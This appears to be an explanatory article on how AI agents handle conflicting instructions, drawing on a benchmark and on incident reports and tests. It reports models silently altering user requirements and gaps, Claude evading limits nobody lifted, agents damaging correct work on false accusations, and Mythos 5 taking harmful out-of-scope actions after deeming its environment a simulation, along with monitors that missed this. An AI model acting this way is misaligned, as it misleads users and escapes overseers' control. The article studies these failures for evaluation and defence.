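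*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle conflicts like this. Each model did 86 everyday tasks three times, which produced 4,644 records. One language model played the user, and another labelled the agents' behaviour in 23 respects. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the model's label matched theirs about 84% of the time.

GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller versions, generally explained the conflict and offered a feasible alternative. Qwen models, and especially Google's, more often broke or changed the user's requirements without making this clear. They also tended to fill in missing information without telling the user. For example, a travel plan might assume the traveller has a car, and someone who relies on buses could book a room before finding out.

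Asking a model how it behaves is a poor substitute for watching it, because the models' descriptions of themselves matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 points. Training one model on another's records left much of the trained model's original behaviour in place, so a developer can't easily copy the habit of disclosure from a model that has it.

Users set these requirements, and breaking one seldom hurts anybody. A model that reports a conflict over hotel prices might still not report one involving a safety rule, especially if it disagrees with the rule or the task.

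### From tests to deployment

The hospital robot should doubt the belief behind the ban while still obeying the ban. Several of these models did the reverse. In Anthropic's July incidents and in the accusation tests, models acted on a false statement despite having evidence against it. In the October cases, Claude got around limits that nobody had lifted. These results come from different models and situations, so they don't prove that one model has both faults to the same degree. But they suggest that developers should measure the two faults separately, because training a model to be generally more deferential might make it better at respecting limits but worse at resisting false accusations.

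In a simulated test, a model that can recognise simulations would behave the same way as one that uses "it's a simulation" as an excuse, but only the first would stop on the real internet. Anthropic built a version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

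Released models also have protection that the models in the evaluations lacked. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it first disclosed, and that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because its assessment repeated the model's false belief that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that checked the network records first would have had evidence independent of the model's reasoning.

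Small changes in the setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another program, although it overlooked the evidence about equally often in both. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 48% and 50% in all four programs. The location of an accusation also mattered. When it was in the project's own background files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in almost 40% of runs.

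A hospital that wanted to use one of these models would therefore have to test it with the hospital's own software and in the wording its staff use. The test should include correct bans as well as mistaken ones, because otherwise an agent that broke every ban would pass.
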